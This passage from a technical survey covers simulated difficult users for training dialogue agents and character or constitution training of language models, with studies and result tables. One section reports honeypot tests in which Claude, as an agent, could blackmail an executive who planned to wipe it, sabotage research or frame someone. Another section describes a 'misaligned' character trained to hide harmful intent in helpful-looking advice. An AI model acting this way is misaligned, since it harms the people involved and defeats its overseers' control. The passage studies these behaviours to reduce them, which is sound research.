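- *Tangents.* The simulator draws a character from Persona Hub, a very large collection of short character descriptions, and writes a remark that suits that character but has nothing to do with the task. If the agent ignores the remark, the user complains.
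- *Impatience.* The user may lose their temper when the agent reports a failure, or when they have supplied everything and the task still isn't done. The chance rises each time, and after the first outburst the user stays cynical to the end.
- *Incomplete messages.* The user writes fragments modelled on real ones, or sends a message cut off in the middle.

A tracker checks which facts the simulated user has given the agent and makes sure the user provides the rest later. Without it, an agent might fail only because the user never mentioned the travel date, and the experiment would not measure how the agent handles difficult people.

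The group tested five models on 89 booking tasks from MultiWOZ, a collection of task dialogues, and 157 airline and shop tasks from the τ-bench benchmark. An agent succeeded if the database ended in exactly the right state. Users who went off on tangents lowered success the most, by an average of 29% relative to cooperative users. The effects varied a great deal between models. On the booking tasks, tangents lowered GPT-4.1-mini's success rate only from 92.7% to 89.3%, but lowered that of the smaller GPT-4.1-nano from 23.6% to 9.8%.

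Every model apologised far more to impatient users. Shim and colleagues suggest that apologising uses up the limited number of steps and annoys the user further. That may be part of the explanation, but on the booking tasks GPT-4.1-nano apologised in 36% of its messages to impatient users and still did slightly better with them than with cooperative ones.

They also trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model by supervised fine-tuning on 1,308 successful booking conversations, with three mixes of users. In both mixed sets, 40% of the conversations had cooperative users. The table gives the success rate with each kind of user.

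| Users in training | Cooperative | Unavailable services | Tangents | Impatience | Incomplete messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative only | 91.6% | 61.2% | 83.1% | 85.1% | 73.0% |
| 15% of each difficult kind | 93.5% | 85.7% | 87.4% | 89.6% | 78.4% |
| 30% incomplete messages, 10% of each other kind | 91.6% | 85.7% | 85.7% | 87.6% | 82.3% |

Training with difficult users helped most with unavailable services, where training on cooperative users had left the largest gap. Performance with cooperative users did not drop, even though they now made up fewer than half of the training conversations. Doubling the share of incomplete messages raised the score for handling them by about 4 points but lowered three other scores by about 2. Because the same simulator produced the training and test conversations, the gains may partly reflect the model's familiarity with that simulator's patterns.

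### Labels and conduct

Many profiles describe who the user is, for example a 62-year-old retired nurse from Ohio. A label like this gives the model plenty of material for vocabulary and topics, but hardly any guidance on what to do when the assistant asks for an order number or contradicts her. Some retired nurses hand over the number at once and others demand to know why it matters. Since the label fits both, a role-play simulator is likely to fall back on its habits as an assistant. (A base model continuing a life story is a different case.)

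In the tangent simulator, a character from Persona Hub supplies the subject of the user's off-topic remark, and a separate rule makes the user complain if the agent ignores it. Kondrup's group turned two of its four demographic conditions into style instructions. A low level of education became "Use simple words and short sentences", and an assertive or hesitant tone represented gender. The other two conditions, first language and insurance status, appeared in the simulated user's opening message.

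Wording alone may still affect the target model. In these longer conversations, models lost up to 12.5% of their previously correct answers on the safety test and more than 17% on health questions. However, the group could not separate the effect of the demographic cues from that of the extra turns.

Neither study compares a bare label with an instruction about conduct, so the case against labels rests mainly on this reasoning. The evidence is better that even a description of conduct can be too weak. Shim's group compared its full simulator with one that had only a description of the difficult behaviours in its prompt. The group tested six pairs of difficult behaviours on the booking tasks. For four pairs, the full simulator's users were 7 to 12 points harder for GPT-4.1-mini, and for the other two they were about equally hard. Human raters also found the full simulator's behaviour more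 realistic in roughly 70% of comparisons.

A rule probably works better than a trait because it specifies when to act. A model told that it is impatient has to judge when a real customer would snap, and its training as an assistant makes it less likely to snap at all. A rule that applies after a failed booking removes the need for that judgement. For the cook, "appeal to your experience when someone disagrees" should therefore work better than "you are proud", and both should work better than stating his age.

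Rules for how a simulated user behaves can be too rigid. If an impatient customer always stays cynical after one outburst, the model being trained cannot be rewarded for calming them down. It could learn to avoid provoking anger, but would get little practice in winning back a customer who is already angry.

### Searching for profiles

Writing good rules by hand is slow, and they depend on what the developer imagines a difficult user to be. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) describes a method that automatically improves a program for writing profiles, rather than the individual profiles.

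The program starts with a list of traits, each with a definition, an instruction for users who have the trait and another for users who lack it. The four initial traits are terse, sceptical, frustrated and ambiguous. A sceptical user challenges claims and asks for sources before each step, while a user who lacks the trait follows guidance without asking for proof.

For each task, the program works in two stages. First, a language model invents up to ten people together, giving each a short description and a yes or no for every trait. Its instructions are to make the people as different as possible and to avoid traits that clash. Inventing them together lets the model take account of the kinds of people already in the group. Second, the model expands each description separately into 150 to 250 words on how that person writes, reacts and answers requests. The simulator receives this longer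 description after its usual instructions, with a reminder that the description changes how the user communicates but not what they want.

Each simulated user then talks to the same agent. The method reduces the user's side of the conversation to 19 numbers, such as words per message, how often the user pushes back, and how much identifying information the user gives in the first message. A classifier trained on real users and default simulated users uses these numbers to estimate how likely the user is to be human.

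A second score, which the paper calls behavioural coverage, compares the whole group with a set of real users. If $F$ is the set of simulated users, $R$ the set of real ones, and each user is a point given by the 19 numbers, the mismatch is

$$\text{err}(F,R) = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r\in R}\min_{f\in F}\lVert r-f\rVert + \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{f\in F}\min_{r\in R}\lVert f-r\rVert$$

The first term grows when some real users have no simulated user near them, and the second grows when some simulated users resemble no real user. The score is $1 - \min(1,\ \text{err}/2d)$, where $d$ is the average distance between two real users.

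The search rates each program by a weighted average of the two scores. Another model reads the most and least convincing conversations and writes a critique. A language model then uses the critique to edit the program, including its prompts and its list of traits. The search keeps the best program for each combination of score ranges, so a program that produces varied but less convincing users can be kept and improved. The search runs for at most 70 rounds.

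On shop tasks with a Qwen model playing the users, the scores were as follows.

| Source of users | Human-likeness | Behavioural coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Default simulator | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Ten profiles from one prompt | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| The program before the search | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| The program after the search | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Real people | 0.95 | 0.61 |

Most of the gain came from the search. Just asking for ten different people achieved little, as did the initial program with its four traits. Coverage was nearly equal for simulated and real people, but the comparison favors the simulated groups because they contained ten conversations per task, while the real groups contained three.

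The successful programs gave simulated users specific instructions instead of adjectives, such as to leave the order number out of the first message or to "answer only one requested field at a time". They also included situations that explained this behaviour, such as a distracted commuter or someone worried about privacy. A second search that began with only polite, forthcoming, trusting and patient traits did at least as well, so the difficult behaviour did not depend on the initial list of traits.

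A high score from the classifier doesn't guarantee that a simulated user behaves like a person. On conversations from WildChat, the final users scored 0.990 for human-likeness, and real people scored 0.989. But on a separate measure of how closely their average behaviour matched that of real users, the final users scored only 50%, compared with 81% for a comparison group of real people. The classifier had learned to distinguish people from the default simulator, and a user can differ from that simulator without behaving much like a person. Human ratings offer some reassurance for the shop tasks, where sixteen raters read 87 conversations and judged the new users human 80.4% of the time, real users 80.0% and default simulated users 46.5%.

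The team then fine-tuned a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model on successful conversations, either with default users alone or with a mixture that included the new ones. Both versions used the same amount of data. In tests with four kinds of difficult user from another research group's simulator, average success on shop tasks rose from 21.3% to 25.0%. Most of the gain came from confused users, with whom success rose from 27.5% to 40.0%. Success with impatient and incoherent users did not change.

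In 239 live chats with 36 people, the model trained on the mixture succeeded 36.4% of the time and the other model 29.5%. The difference is about 7 percentage points, or a relative gain of 23%, which is the paper's headline figure. If the chats were independent, this difference would be only slightly more than one standard error. Unwanted actions fell from 18.6% to 10.2%, a somewhat clearer difference. The participants played assigned customers and could use cards suggesting what to say or feel next, so the study is closer to real use than a simulation is, but it isn't a trial with ordinary customers.

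### Covering the combinations

Once the settings are separate, the developer still has to choose which combinations to use. With 4 attitudes, 5 goals and 5 kinds of pressure there are 100. If the developer draws 100 profiles at random, giving each combination an equal chance, the expected number of different ones is

$$100\left(1-0.99^{100}\right)\approx 63$$

If each conversation draws one of 100 equally likely combinations of attitude, goal and pressure at random, 100 conversations will miss about 37 combinations on average. The hostile user who hides a goal and claims a consensus that doesn't exist may be among them. With 300 conversations, about five combinations are still missed on average, and covering all of them takes about 519. Going through a shuffled list of the combinations instead guarantees that each one appears within 100 conversations.

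A full list soon becomes too long, since six settings with five options each give 15,625 combinations. The developer can instead require every *pair* of options from different settings to occur together at least once. The smaller example then needs only 25 profiles, one for each combination of goal and pressure, with the attitudes arranged so that each occurs with every goal and every pressure. A standard design called an orthogonal array also covers every pair for the six settings in 25 profiles. Covering pairs can still miss a difficulty that arises only when three particular options occur together.

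Treating all combinations equally has a drawback, because some are rare or implausible. Shim and colleagues point out that impatience and tangents are an unnatural pair, since a customer in a hurry seldom stops to chat. A developer can remove such cases, run the remaining list once, and draw further profiles in proportion to how common each kind of user is. The random draws give a better estimate of how the target will perform in ordinary use, but the list is more reliable for exposing it to rare users.

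Both methods determine only the partner's instructions, and a partner told to be hostile may still write politely. The developer therefore has to count the combinations again in the finished conversations.

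## How the target's replies are written, corrected and selected

A partner that follows its profile only supplies a situation, and what the target learns depends on which reply the developer keeps for training. Suppose the cook has just snapped that his pasta has taken five minutes for twenty years. Keeping a reply that explains the boiling point again teaches the target to repeat itself to angry people, while keeping one that asks what he cooks in teaches it to look for the missing fact.

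The target writes few good replies before training, so developers who want a particular character usually begin with a *constitution*, a written description of the values and traits the target should have. In June 2024, Anthropic published an account of how it trains the character of its Claude models. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Character Training* that the method builds on Constitutional AI, an earlier technique in which a model criticises its own answers against written principles, but that Anthropic has not disclosed the full details.

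### From a constitution to a reply

The most direct method is to put the constitution in a model's prompt and let it answer. This model, the *teacher*, can be a stronger model or the target itself. The developer then deletes the constitution and trains the target on what remains. With $K$ for the constitution and $H$ for the conversation so far, the teacher $\pi_T$ writes a reply $y$, and the target $\pi_\theta$ learns to produce it without the prompt:

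$$y \sim \pi_T(\cdot \mid K, H), \qquad \mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid H)$$

Researchers call this *context distillation*. Removing the constitution $K$ from the prompt during training teaches the target to show the character by default. If $K$ stayed in the prompt, the target could learn to show the character only when the constitution is present.

A prompted teacher doesn't always follow its constitution, so some developers also correct its replies. In *Beyond Preferences* (2026), a model answers the user, criticises the answer against one principle and lists the changes needed, then writes a new answer using only that list. For the cook, the criticism might be that the draft doesn't account for his five minutes, and the new answer would ask about his pot. The target trains on the user's question and the new answer, but not the draft or the criticism.

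Filtering is simpler. A judge model reads replies and discards the bad ones, so it can only keep what some model already writes. If 5% of a model's replies ask the cook about his pot, the chance that twenty attempts include at least one such reply is $1-0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. If the model never asks, filtering will not help. The judge's criterion also matters, because a judge that rejects only flattery will accept a curt repetition of the boiling point.

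Preference training also needs a worse reply for comparison. Rewriting already provides one, because the draft answers the same message as the revision. *Reflect* (2026) uses 1,664 revised replies for supervised fine-tuning and 1,364 pairs of original and revised replies for DPO. However, DPO teaches the target every consistent difference within the pairs. If the revisions are always longer, the target learns to write longer replies as well as to follow the principles.

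Developers often combine these methods. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) had a model answer with a constitution in its prompt, kept only the examples in which both the reasoning and the answer fitted the constitution, and removed the constitution from the prompts before training on them. They then used reinforcement learning, with a judge that checked new answers against the constitution.

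### Eleven characters for three models

Maiya's team published the first open implementation of character training, including the code, data and trained models. They trained each of three small assistants (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) to take on 11 characters. Eight differ mostly in manner: sarcastic, humorous, remorseful, nonchalant, impulsive, sycophantic, mathematical and poetic. The other three concern values. The *flourishing* character tells hard truths and puts humanity's wellbeing first, the *loving* one offers gentle support, and the *misaligned* one hides harmful intent in advice that looks helpful.

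Each constitution is a list of about ten first-person statements. The humorous character, for example, is comfortable joking about its own imperfections. The researchers wrote the lists by hand and adjusted them after testing early models.

The first stage of training is distillation. The researchers give a larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, the constitution and tell it to embody it without mentioning it, which keeps its replies from referring to a prompt the smaller model will never see. GLM reasons before it answers, so the researchers begin its reasoning for it with a statement that it wants its response to fit its traits. They leave the reasoning out of the training data. The smaller model answers the same questions without the constitution. In each DPO pair, GLM's reply is the chosen response and the smaller model's is the rejected one.

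The questions come from LIMA, an existing set of instructions, and from new prompts that bring out particular traits. The researchers wrote several prompts by hand for each statement in a constitution, and another model extended the list. These targeted prompts greatly reduced the amount of data needed. This stage used an average of about 6 million tokens for each combination of model and character.

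The researchers added two terms to the DPO loss. One penalises the model for moving too far from its starting point. The other, with a weight of 0.1, directly rewards a higher probability for the chosen reply. DPO alone doesn't guarantee this increase, because it can make both replies less probable as long as the rejected one falls further.

The two replies in each of these pairs differ in author as well as in character, so the small model may pick up some of GLM's general habits along with the sarcasm or warmth.

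The second stage, *introspection*, uses text that the newly trained model writes about itself. The researchers gave it ten tasks, such as writing a letter to an earlier version of itself or an encyclopedia-style biography, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. In one of these 10,000 *self-reflections*, the nonchalant Llama wrote that its name stood for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI" and listed eight principles it lived by. The model wrote with the constitution in its prompt, which the researchers removed before training on these texts.

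They also generated 2,000 *self-interactions*, conversations of ten turns between two copies of the model. After each turn, the software swapped the labels for user and assistant, so the model always wrote as the assistant. In half of the conversations the copies could discuss any topic, and in the other half the researchers prompted them to reflect on themselves. Shorter conversations tended to be uncreative, while longer ones could become too esoteric to follow. The wording was much more varied than in the self-reflections, and the researchers found that including the self-interactions improved the final model's writing.

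The researchers then trained the model on all 12,000 texts with supervised fine-tuning. For the self-interactions, they kept a prompt explaining that the other speaker was a copy, because otherwise the model would learn to treat ordinary users as copies of itself.

### How well the characters held

Models' descriptions of their own personalities are a poor guide to their behaviour, so Maiya and colleagues measured preferences indirectly. They offered a model two traits from a list of about 150, such as *pedantic* and *supportive*, and told it to adopt one without naming its choice. The model then answered a real user's prompt from WildChat, and a judge guessed which trait it had chosen. The researchers used 25,000 of these choices to calculate an Elo score for each trait, as used to rate chess players, so traits that the model usually chose scored high.

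The average correlation between the three models' rankings of the traits rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the loving constitution. All three models had the same teacher, GLM, so part of this agreement may reflect GLM's manner. Training also suppressed traits that conflict with the constitution. Both the loving and the flourishing characters became less likely to choose arrogance, although their constitutions describe only the behaviour the researchers wanted.

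The researchers next tested whether they could make the models drop their characters. They added one of eight instructions to each of 500 prompts, telling the model, for example, to stop role-playing or to answer in its normal way. A small text classifier then predicted which of the 11 characters had written each reply. They compared full character training with distillation alone, with a system prompt containing the constitution, and with *activation steering*, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity as it writes. On average across the models, full character training kept the replies recognisable most reliably. Characters set by system prompts were easily lost, and steering worked fairly well on Llama and Gemma but poorly on Qwen.

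A model passes this test by staying sarcastic, but that is not always desirable. To pass, it has to ignore one instruction to write in the style of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant and another to use a neutral tone, and users can reasonably make both requests.

Another test began with an ordinary reply from the original model, which set an out-of-character example. The user then wrote "Tell me more", and the trained model had to continue. The researchers scored the classifier's guesses with F1, which is 1 when the classifier finds every reply by a character and attributes no others to it. On Llama, F1 was 0.79 after distillation alone and 0.95 after both distillation and introspection.

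They also had a judge model choose the more coherent of two replies, given the intended character. They kept only verdicts that stayed the same when the order of the replies was swapped. Below the F1 results, the table gives the share of comparisons that full character training won.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 on the follow-up, distillation only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
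| F1 on the follow-up, with introspection | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| More coherent than a system prompt | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |
| More coherent than steering | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.1% |
| More coherent than distillation only | 77.0% | 75.4% | 87.9% |

Introspection improves results consistently, but it is less clear why. The stage adds about 8 million tokens of training, and the paper has no comparison with a model given the same amount of extra distillation data. Maiya's group suggests varying the amount, diversity and source of the introspective text to find out why it helps.

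Most of these results also depend on other models' judgements. GLM 4.5 Air wrote the chosen replies for training, identified the traits in the preference test and judged coherence, so it may have favoured replies that resembled its own. The F1 scores come from a classifier that detects a character's typical language, and it could give a caricature a high score because exaggerated traits are easy to detect. The researchers acknowledge the risk of bias and circularity, and recommend human raters and additional judges.

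Scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning changed little, according to the paper, except for the misaligned character, whose constitution calls for subtly bad advice. However, Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, fell from 54.7% to 47.9% with the flourishing character and to 47.4% with the loving one. The standard errors were slightly over 1 point.

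### A partner with the same character

Open Character Training includes simulated conversations, but the simulated user is always a copy of the target with the same character. A loving model, for example, talks only to another loving model and never to a user who finds its gentleness irritating. The distillation data don't fill this gap, because each example contains only one user message and one reply.

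None of the tests varies the user's personality either. "Tell me more" is a mild, fixed message, and the instructions to break character are in the same message as the question. The results show that a model can stay in character despite certain instructions and an out-of-character example, but not how well it would do so over ten turns with someone like the cook.

In *Opening the black box of character training*, Lambert (2025) contrasts this work with collections such as Persona Hub. Those collections supply thousands of characters to make training data varied, whereas character training refines one narrow personality. The two could be combined, with many characters on the user's side and one on the assistant's. Lambert, a co-author of the paper, thinks that a character is easy to imprint but that it is hard to make data that match the developer's intentions, because an attempt to enforce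 a personality can easily go wrong in an unexpected way.

### Good behaviour with and without good reasons

Anthropic's researchers ran into that difficulty when they tried to correct a fault in Claude 4. In fictional tests, the model worked as an autonomous agent and could pursue its goal by unethical means. In one test, it read company emails, learned that an executive planned to wipe it and was having an affair, and could blackmail him. Researchers call such a tempting set-up a *honeypot*. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports training experiments with Claude Sonnet 4. Before this extra training, the model misbehaved in an average of 22% of cases across three honeypot tests, which covered blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

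The researchers first generated scenarios that closely resembled the tests and had a judge keep only transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation to misbehave. Supervised fine-tuning on about 10,000 of these, or some 30 million tokens, reduced misbehaviour only to 15%. Filtering with the scoring model from Anthropic's ordinary preference training worked even less well. The researchers think that model was poor at identifying appropriate behaviour in such settings.

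They then added an extra instruction to the system prompt when the model wrote the replies, and deleted it before training. The best version of this instruction told the model to admit uncertainty, work openly within established rules, oppose deception, and argue against unjust rules while leaving the final decision to people. Training on the resulting replies reduced misbehaviour to about 3%. A partial repeat with exactly 8,000 transcripts in each set gave similar results, so the difference did not come from the amount of data. With about 85 million tokens, the rate fell to about 1%.

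Kutasov's group attributes the improvement to the reasons given in the replies. In the examples they quote, the assistant refuses to cheat with or without the extra instruction. With the instruction, it also discusses why altering records would be wrong and how to use proper channels to raise the unfairness it sees. These reasons are part of the explanation a user would see, because the researchers had switched off the model's private reasoning.

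The comparison shows that two sets of replies with the same final action can teach very different lessons. It shows less clearly which difference between the sets matters, because the instruction also made replies more deferential and more open about uncertainty, and either change could help in these tests. Even the quoted reply written without the instruction contains some moral reasoning, so the two sets differ in degree.

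In one variation, the researchers added an instruction at training time rather than deleting one. They told the target to stop at nothing to achieve its goals, then followed that instruction with well-behaved replies. This reduced misbehaviour further, plausibly because the target learned to behave well even when its prompt encouraged the opposite.

### Advice for someone else's dilemma

Training a model on copies of a test can improve its behavior on that test but not in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on the artificial honeypots, almost never blackmailed anyone in the evaluation. In situations very different from the honeypots, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on them.

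Kutasov and colleagues therefore built a dataset in which the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. They call it *difficult advice*, and describe its construction in six steps:

1. Divide the constitution into smaller sections.
2. Invent situations in which a user needs help with a difficult problem of moderately high stakes, such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated work.
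3. Have Claude draft the prompt.
4. Have Claude review the draft prompt and improve it.
5. Generate a reply, with an added instruction that encourages Claude to follow the constitution.
6. Have Claude read the whole transcript alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrite the reply to fit it as closely as possible.

For the fourth step, the researchers told Claude that its simulated users tended to introduce themselves by name, give too much background and write long, neatly organised messages. System prompts too often began the same way or described abilities that the model could detect it lacked. Claude also received a trial reply to each draft prompt. If the assistant rejected the premise, for instance, the scenario was probably too far-fetched.

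In the example the researchers publish, the simulated user is a security architect for a regional power grid. Staff must approve any automatic defence that could affect more than 10% of the network, and attackers exploit the delay. The architect asks whether to raise the limit. The assistant declines to pick a number and explains that the people who run the grid should decide. It then asks whether anyone has fixed the cause of an earlier automated blackout, and suggests automating small, reversible measures and requiring human approval for serious ones.

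Training on 3 million tokens of this material matched the result of training on 85 million tokens of honeypots. The model trained on it also had the best overall score on an older, broader automated check for misaligned behaviour. The table lists the results of the honeypot tests.

| Extra training data | Amount | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Honeypots, filtered for good behaviour | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
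| Honeypots, replies written with the best instruction | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same method with more data | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Difficult advice, all six steps | 3 million tokens | about 1% |
| Difficult advice without the prompt rewrite | – | 2% |
| Difficult advice without the reply rewrite | – | 19% |

The figure of about 1% for the full advice data is inferred from Kutasov and colleagues' description of the drop from 19% as a 19-fold reduction. Their introduction, however, gives the rate as zero.

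Without the last step, training on difficult advice barely helped, even though the model had been instructed to follow the constitution when it wrote the replies. An added instruction was enough for the honeypot data. The honeypots closely resemble the tests, so a decent reply there may already show the required behaviour. Training on advice to a grid architect has to change how the model behaves in a very different setting, and small departures from the constitution may matter more.

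Removing the prompt rewrite changed the rate by about a point, within the margin of error, so making the simulated users more natural had no clear effect on these tests. This is weak evidence about how realistic simulated users need to be in general, because the tests measure what an autonomous agent does when tempted and would not count misjudging an impatient or confused person as a failure.

The advice data also appear to consist of single exchanges. The published example has one system prompt, one user message and one reply, and each step of the method refers to one prompt and one response. Kutasov's group doesn't say whether the whole dataset has this form. *Constitutional adapters* (2026), by another team, follows the same approach and describes each of its advice transcripts as a system prompt, a user message and a reply. If Anthropic's data have the same form, the architect never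 objects to the advice, and the assistant never has to defend or revise it.

### Teaching the constitution outside conversation

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on synthetic documents about a constitution, written like ordinary internet text such as blog posts and podcast transcripts. They converted sets of these documents into chats in which a user asks about the assistant's values and the reply contains the same information. Models trained on the documents remembered the constitution more accurately and invented parts of it less often than models trained on the chats, but did only slightly better on open-ended questions about values. The researchers suspect that models learn facts mainly from documents and learn how to use them from chats.

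Training on fiction also helped. The stories show an AI acting in line with the constitution and narrate its reasons, which a conversation transcript does less naturally. Training on a large set of documents that emphasized such stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The advantage persisted after reinforcement learning.

Kutasov's group also varied the system prompts and tool descriptions in conversations without changing the user's messages. In Anthropic's existing environments for training models to handle harmful requests, most conversations had a very simple system prompt or none. The researchers wrote more varied and complex system prompts and added descriptions of tools that the model could call but that were no use for the task. When reinforcement learning included these environments, the model improved faster on the honeypot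 tests. The researchers describe the improvement as small but significant.

This is evidence that variety in training helps, but not that variety among users does, since every user still wrote the same words. A developer who adds new simulated users and new system prompts together could easily attribute an improvement to the users when it came from the prompts.

### Other constitutions and other models

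Experiments by Khursheed and colleagues weigh against Anthropic's claim about reasons. The researchers trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on three constitutions with the same five rules. Two of the rules are arbitrary preferences, for America and for certain cheeses, which make it easy to check whether training has worked. The first constitution gives no reasons. The second says that the model must follow the rules because they are in its constitution. The third derives the other rules from America's interests. For example, the model should avoid harm because this helps the world trust American AI.

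The models learned the preferences and could give the reasons they had been taught, but the choice of constitution made little difference to their results on tests of misalignment, honesty and capability. On the same kind of honeypot test that Anthropic used, models trained with either of the first two constitutions took harmful actions somewhat more often than the original gpt-oss-20b, and models trained with the third took them about as often. Later reinforcement learning that rewarded rule-breaking could still teach the trained models to break their rules.

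These results don't directly contradict Anthropic's, because national interest is an odd reason for honesty and a constitution based on ethical reasons might do better. In all three versions, the model also had instructions to consider its constitution before answering, so even the rules without reasons prompted some reasoning about how to apply them. Still, adding a justification to a constitution evidently doesn't guarantee better behaviour. Anthropic's largest gains came from changing the replies themselves.

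The wording of a constitution may matter more than the reasons it gives. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained four models to be moderately cautious with money and other resources. The models were meant to prefer a guaranteed $40 to a 50% chance of $100, but a 75% chance of $600 to a guaranteed $5. They compared constitutions that state what the model is ("I am risk-averse") with ones that give procedures to follow whenever a decision involves resources. Statements worked better on all four models, and adding worked examples usually made the results worse.

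For simulated users, the better evidence supports the reverse, that a rule about when to complain works better than a label such as "impatient". The two findings are compatible because a simulated user has to do a particular thing at a foreseeable moment, whereas a target has to act well in situations that nobody has listed.

Dhoot's group also replaced preference pairs with *on-policy distillation*. The target writes a reply $y$ without the constitution, and a frozen copy of the same model, $\pi_0$, which does have the constitution in its prompt, gives the probability of each word the target chose. Training reduces

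$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid H)}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid H)}{\pi_0(y \mid K, H)}\right]$$

This quantity is zero, its minimum, when the target without the constitution writes exactly as the copy does with it. The target is trained on its own replies, with a correction for every token, so nobody has to collect good answers in advance. But it can only learn behaviour that the prompted copy already shows.

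All four models readily followed the constitution when it was in the prompt, but they did not learn it equally well from training. The two Gemma models came close to matching their prompted copies, while the two Qwen models improved early and then levelled off. The Gemma models changed little over the first few million tokens and then improved sharply, so a developer who stopped early would have concluded that the method had failed. Training also strengthened all four models' preference for immediate rewards over later ones, a side effect that none of the constitutions specified.

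## How the choice of partners changes what reinforcement learning teaches

When a developer writes, corrects or filters the training replies, the target copies behaviour that someone has already approved. Reinforcement learning on whole conversations instead strengthens whatever behaviour scores well with the target's training partners, so the choice of partners helps determine what counts as a good reply.

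### Average and worst-case reward

Let $J_c(\theta)$ be the target's expected score in conversations with partner $c$, and let $\rho(c)$ be the share of training conversations that use that partner. Developers normally maximise the average, but they could instead maximise the score with whichever partner the target handles worst:

$$J_{\text{avg}}(\theta) = \sum_c \rho(c)\, J_c(\theta) \qquad\qquad J_{\text{worst}}(\theta) = \min_c J_c(\theta)$$

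The two objectives can prefer different behaviour. In this invented example, training could arrive at either of two *policies*, or ways of choosing replies.

| | Cooperative partner | Vague partner | Hostile partner | Average, weights 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | Average, equal weights | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 90 | 60 | 40 | 82 | 63.3 | 40 |
| Policy 2 | 80 | 70 | 70 | 78 | 73.3 | 70 |

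If 80% of the partners are cooperative, training favours policy 1, which answers quickly but does badly when a partner is rude. If cooperative, vague and hostile partners are weighted equally, training favours policy 2. When $v$ is the share of vague partners and $h$ the share of hostile ones, policy 1 scores $10 - 20v - 40h$ points more than policy 2. With no vague partners, training therefore favours policy 2 once more than a quarter of the partners are hostile.

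The worst-case objective needs no weights, but a single partner who can't be satisfied can make it useless. Suppose the developer adds a user who insults the target and leaves after the first reply, whatever the target says, and both policies score 5 with this user. The minimum is then 5 for both, so the objective no longer gives a reason to prefer either one.

GRPO scores each rollout against the mean of a group of rollouts from the same starting point. If every rollout with a hostile partner scores 2, each one equals the mean and the model being trained learns nothing from them. A partner therefore needs to be difficult enough that some replies fail and manageable enough that others succeed. The rollouts in a group also need the same partner profile. Otherwise a mediocre reply to an easy partner would outscore a good reply to a difficult one, and training would reinforce the mediocre reply.

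### A policy fitted to one user

A target can also score highly by learning the habits of a particular partner. *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies* (Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues, 2005) demonstrated this with telephone systems for booking flights. At the time, researchers usually tested a learned policy on the same simulated user used to train it.

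The group built three simulated users from 697 recorded calls. The simplest, the Bigram model, chose each response by how often real users had given it after the system's last action. The Levin model kept only sensible pairs of question and answer, and the Pietquin model added a goal, a memory and a level of satisfaction. The system had to collect and confirm four facts, such as the destination and the date. It scored 25 points for each fact collected and 25 for each confirmed, and lost a point for each action.

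The policy trained with the Bigram user scored 129.9 with that user but only 62.9 with the Pietquin user. The best hand-written system had scored 108.2 in its real calls. The policy had learned to repeat back a fact it had heard ("You're flying to London") without asking anything. The Bigram user always answered such a remark, but the Pietquin user often said nothing, so the system kept talking without getting a reply and lost points. Policies trained with the two better simulators did well with all three users.

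Testing a policy with partners it did not train with is now called *cross-simulator evaluation*. It can expose a weakness only if the simulators differ in the behaviour that would reveal it. In the study by Schatzmann's group, all three learned policies began by asking for all four facts at once, which would overwhelm many callers, but none of the simulators modelled a caller who loses track. The group also did not test the policies on live users. Real calls tended to go better the more closely they resembled the Pietquin policy, but the correlation was only 0.28.

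### Changing only the partner

Suh and colleagues carried out a similar comparison with chat models, and then tested the results on people. They trained separate copies of one small target, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with the same judges, scoring instructions and algorithm. Only the partner varied, and all four partners in the main comparison used the same 14-billion-parameter model:

- a plain role-play simulator, with a prompt taken from COLLABLLM
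- the same simulator, but with a real user's first message from WildChat to open the conversation
- the simulator with real openings and a randomly chosen description, which made the user ordinary, impatient, a careless typist, or prone to side questions that the assistant could not answer
- a simulator fine-tuned on WildChat users' messages, as UserLM-8b was, which also started from real openings

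Each training run took about three days on eight graphics processors and used roughly 100,000 simulated conversations.

For the user study, the group recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. Each participant exchanged at least five messages with two unnamed assistants, whose replies appeared side by side. Each time, the participant picked the better reply, and the conversation continued from it.

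People preferred the target trained with the plain role-play simulator to the untrained one 50.6% of the time (95% confidence interval 46.5% to 54.9%), so the training made no detectable difference to them. They preferred the target trained with the fine-tuned simulator to the untrained one 58.1% of the time, and to the role-play version 57.3% of the time. The confidence intervals for both of these results are above 50%.

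Participants often described the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator as natural and attentive to context, though some found it long-winded. They praised the one trained with the role-play simulator for complete drafts and clear structure but often called it stiff. Both assistants always continued from the reply the participant had picked, so each often had to build on a reply the other had written. The study therefore measures the quality of single replies within a conversation better than how well either assistant handles a whole conversation.

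The group also used WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations in which the assistant writes only the last reply. Three judge models not used in training checked each reply against requirements specific to that conversation, and the reply that met more of them won. The margins of error on the win rates are just under 3 points.

| Training | Win rate against the untrained target | Requirements met |
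|---|---|---|
| None | – | 51.1% |
| Role-play simulator | 55.4% | 53.6% |
| Role-play, real openings | 59.9% | 56.6% |
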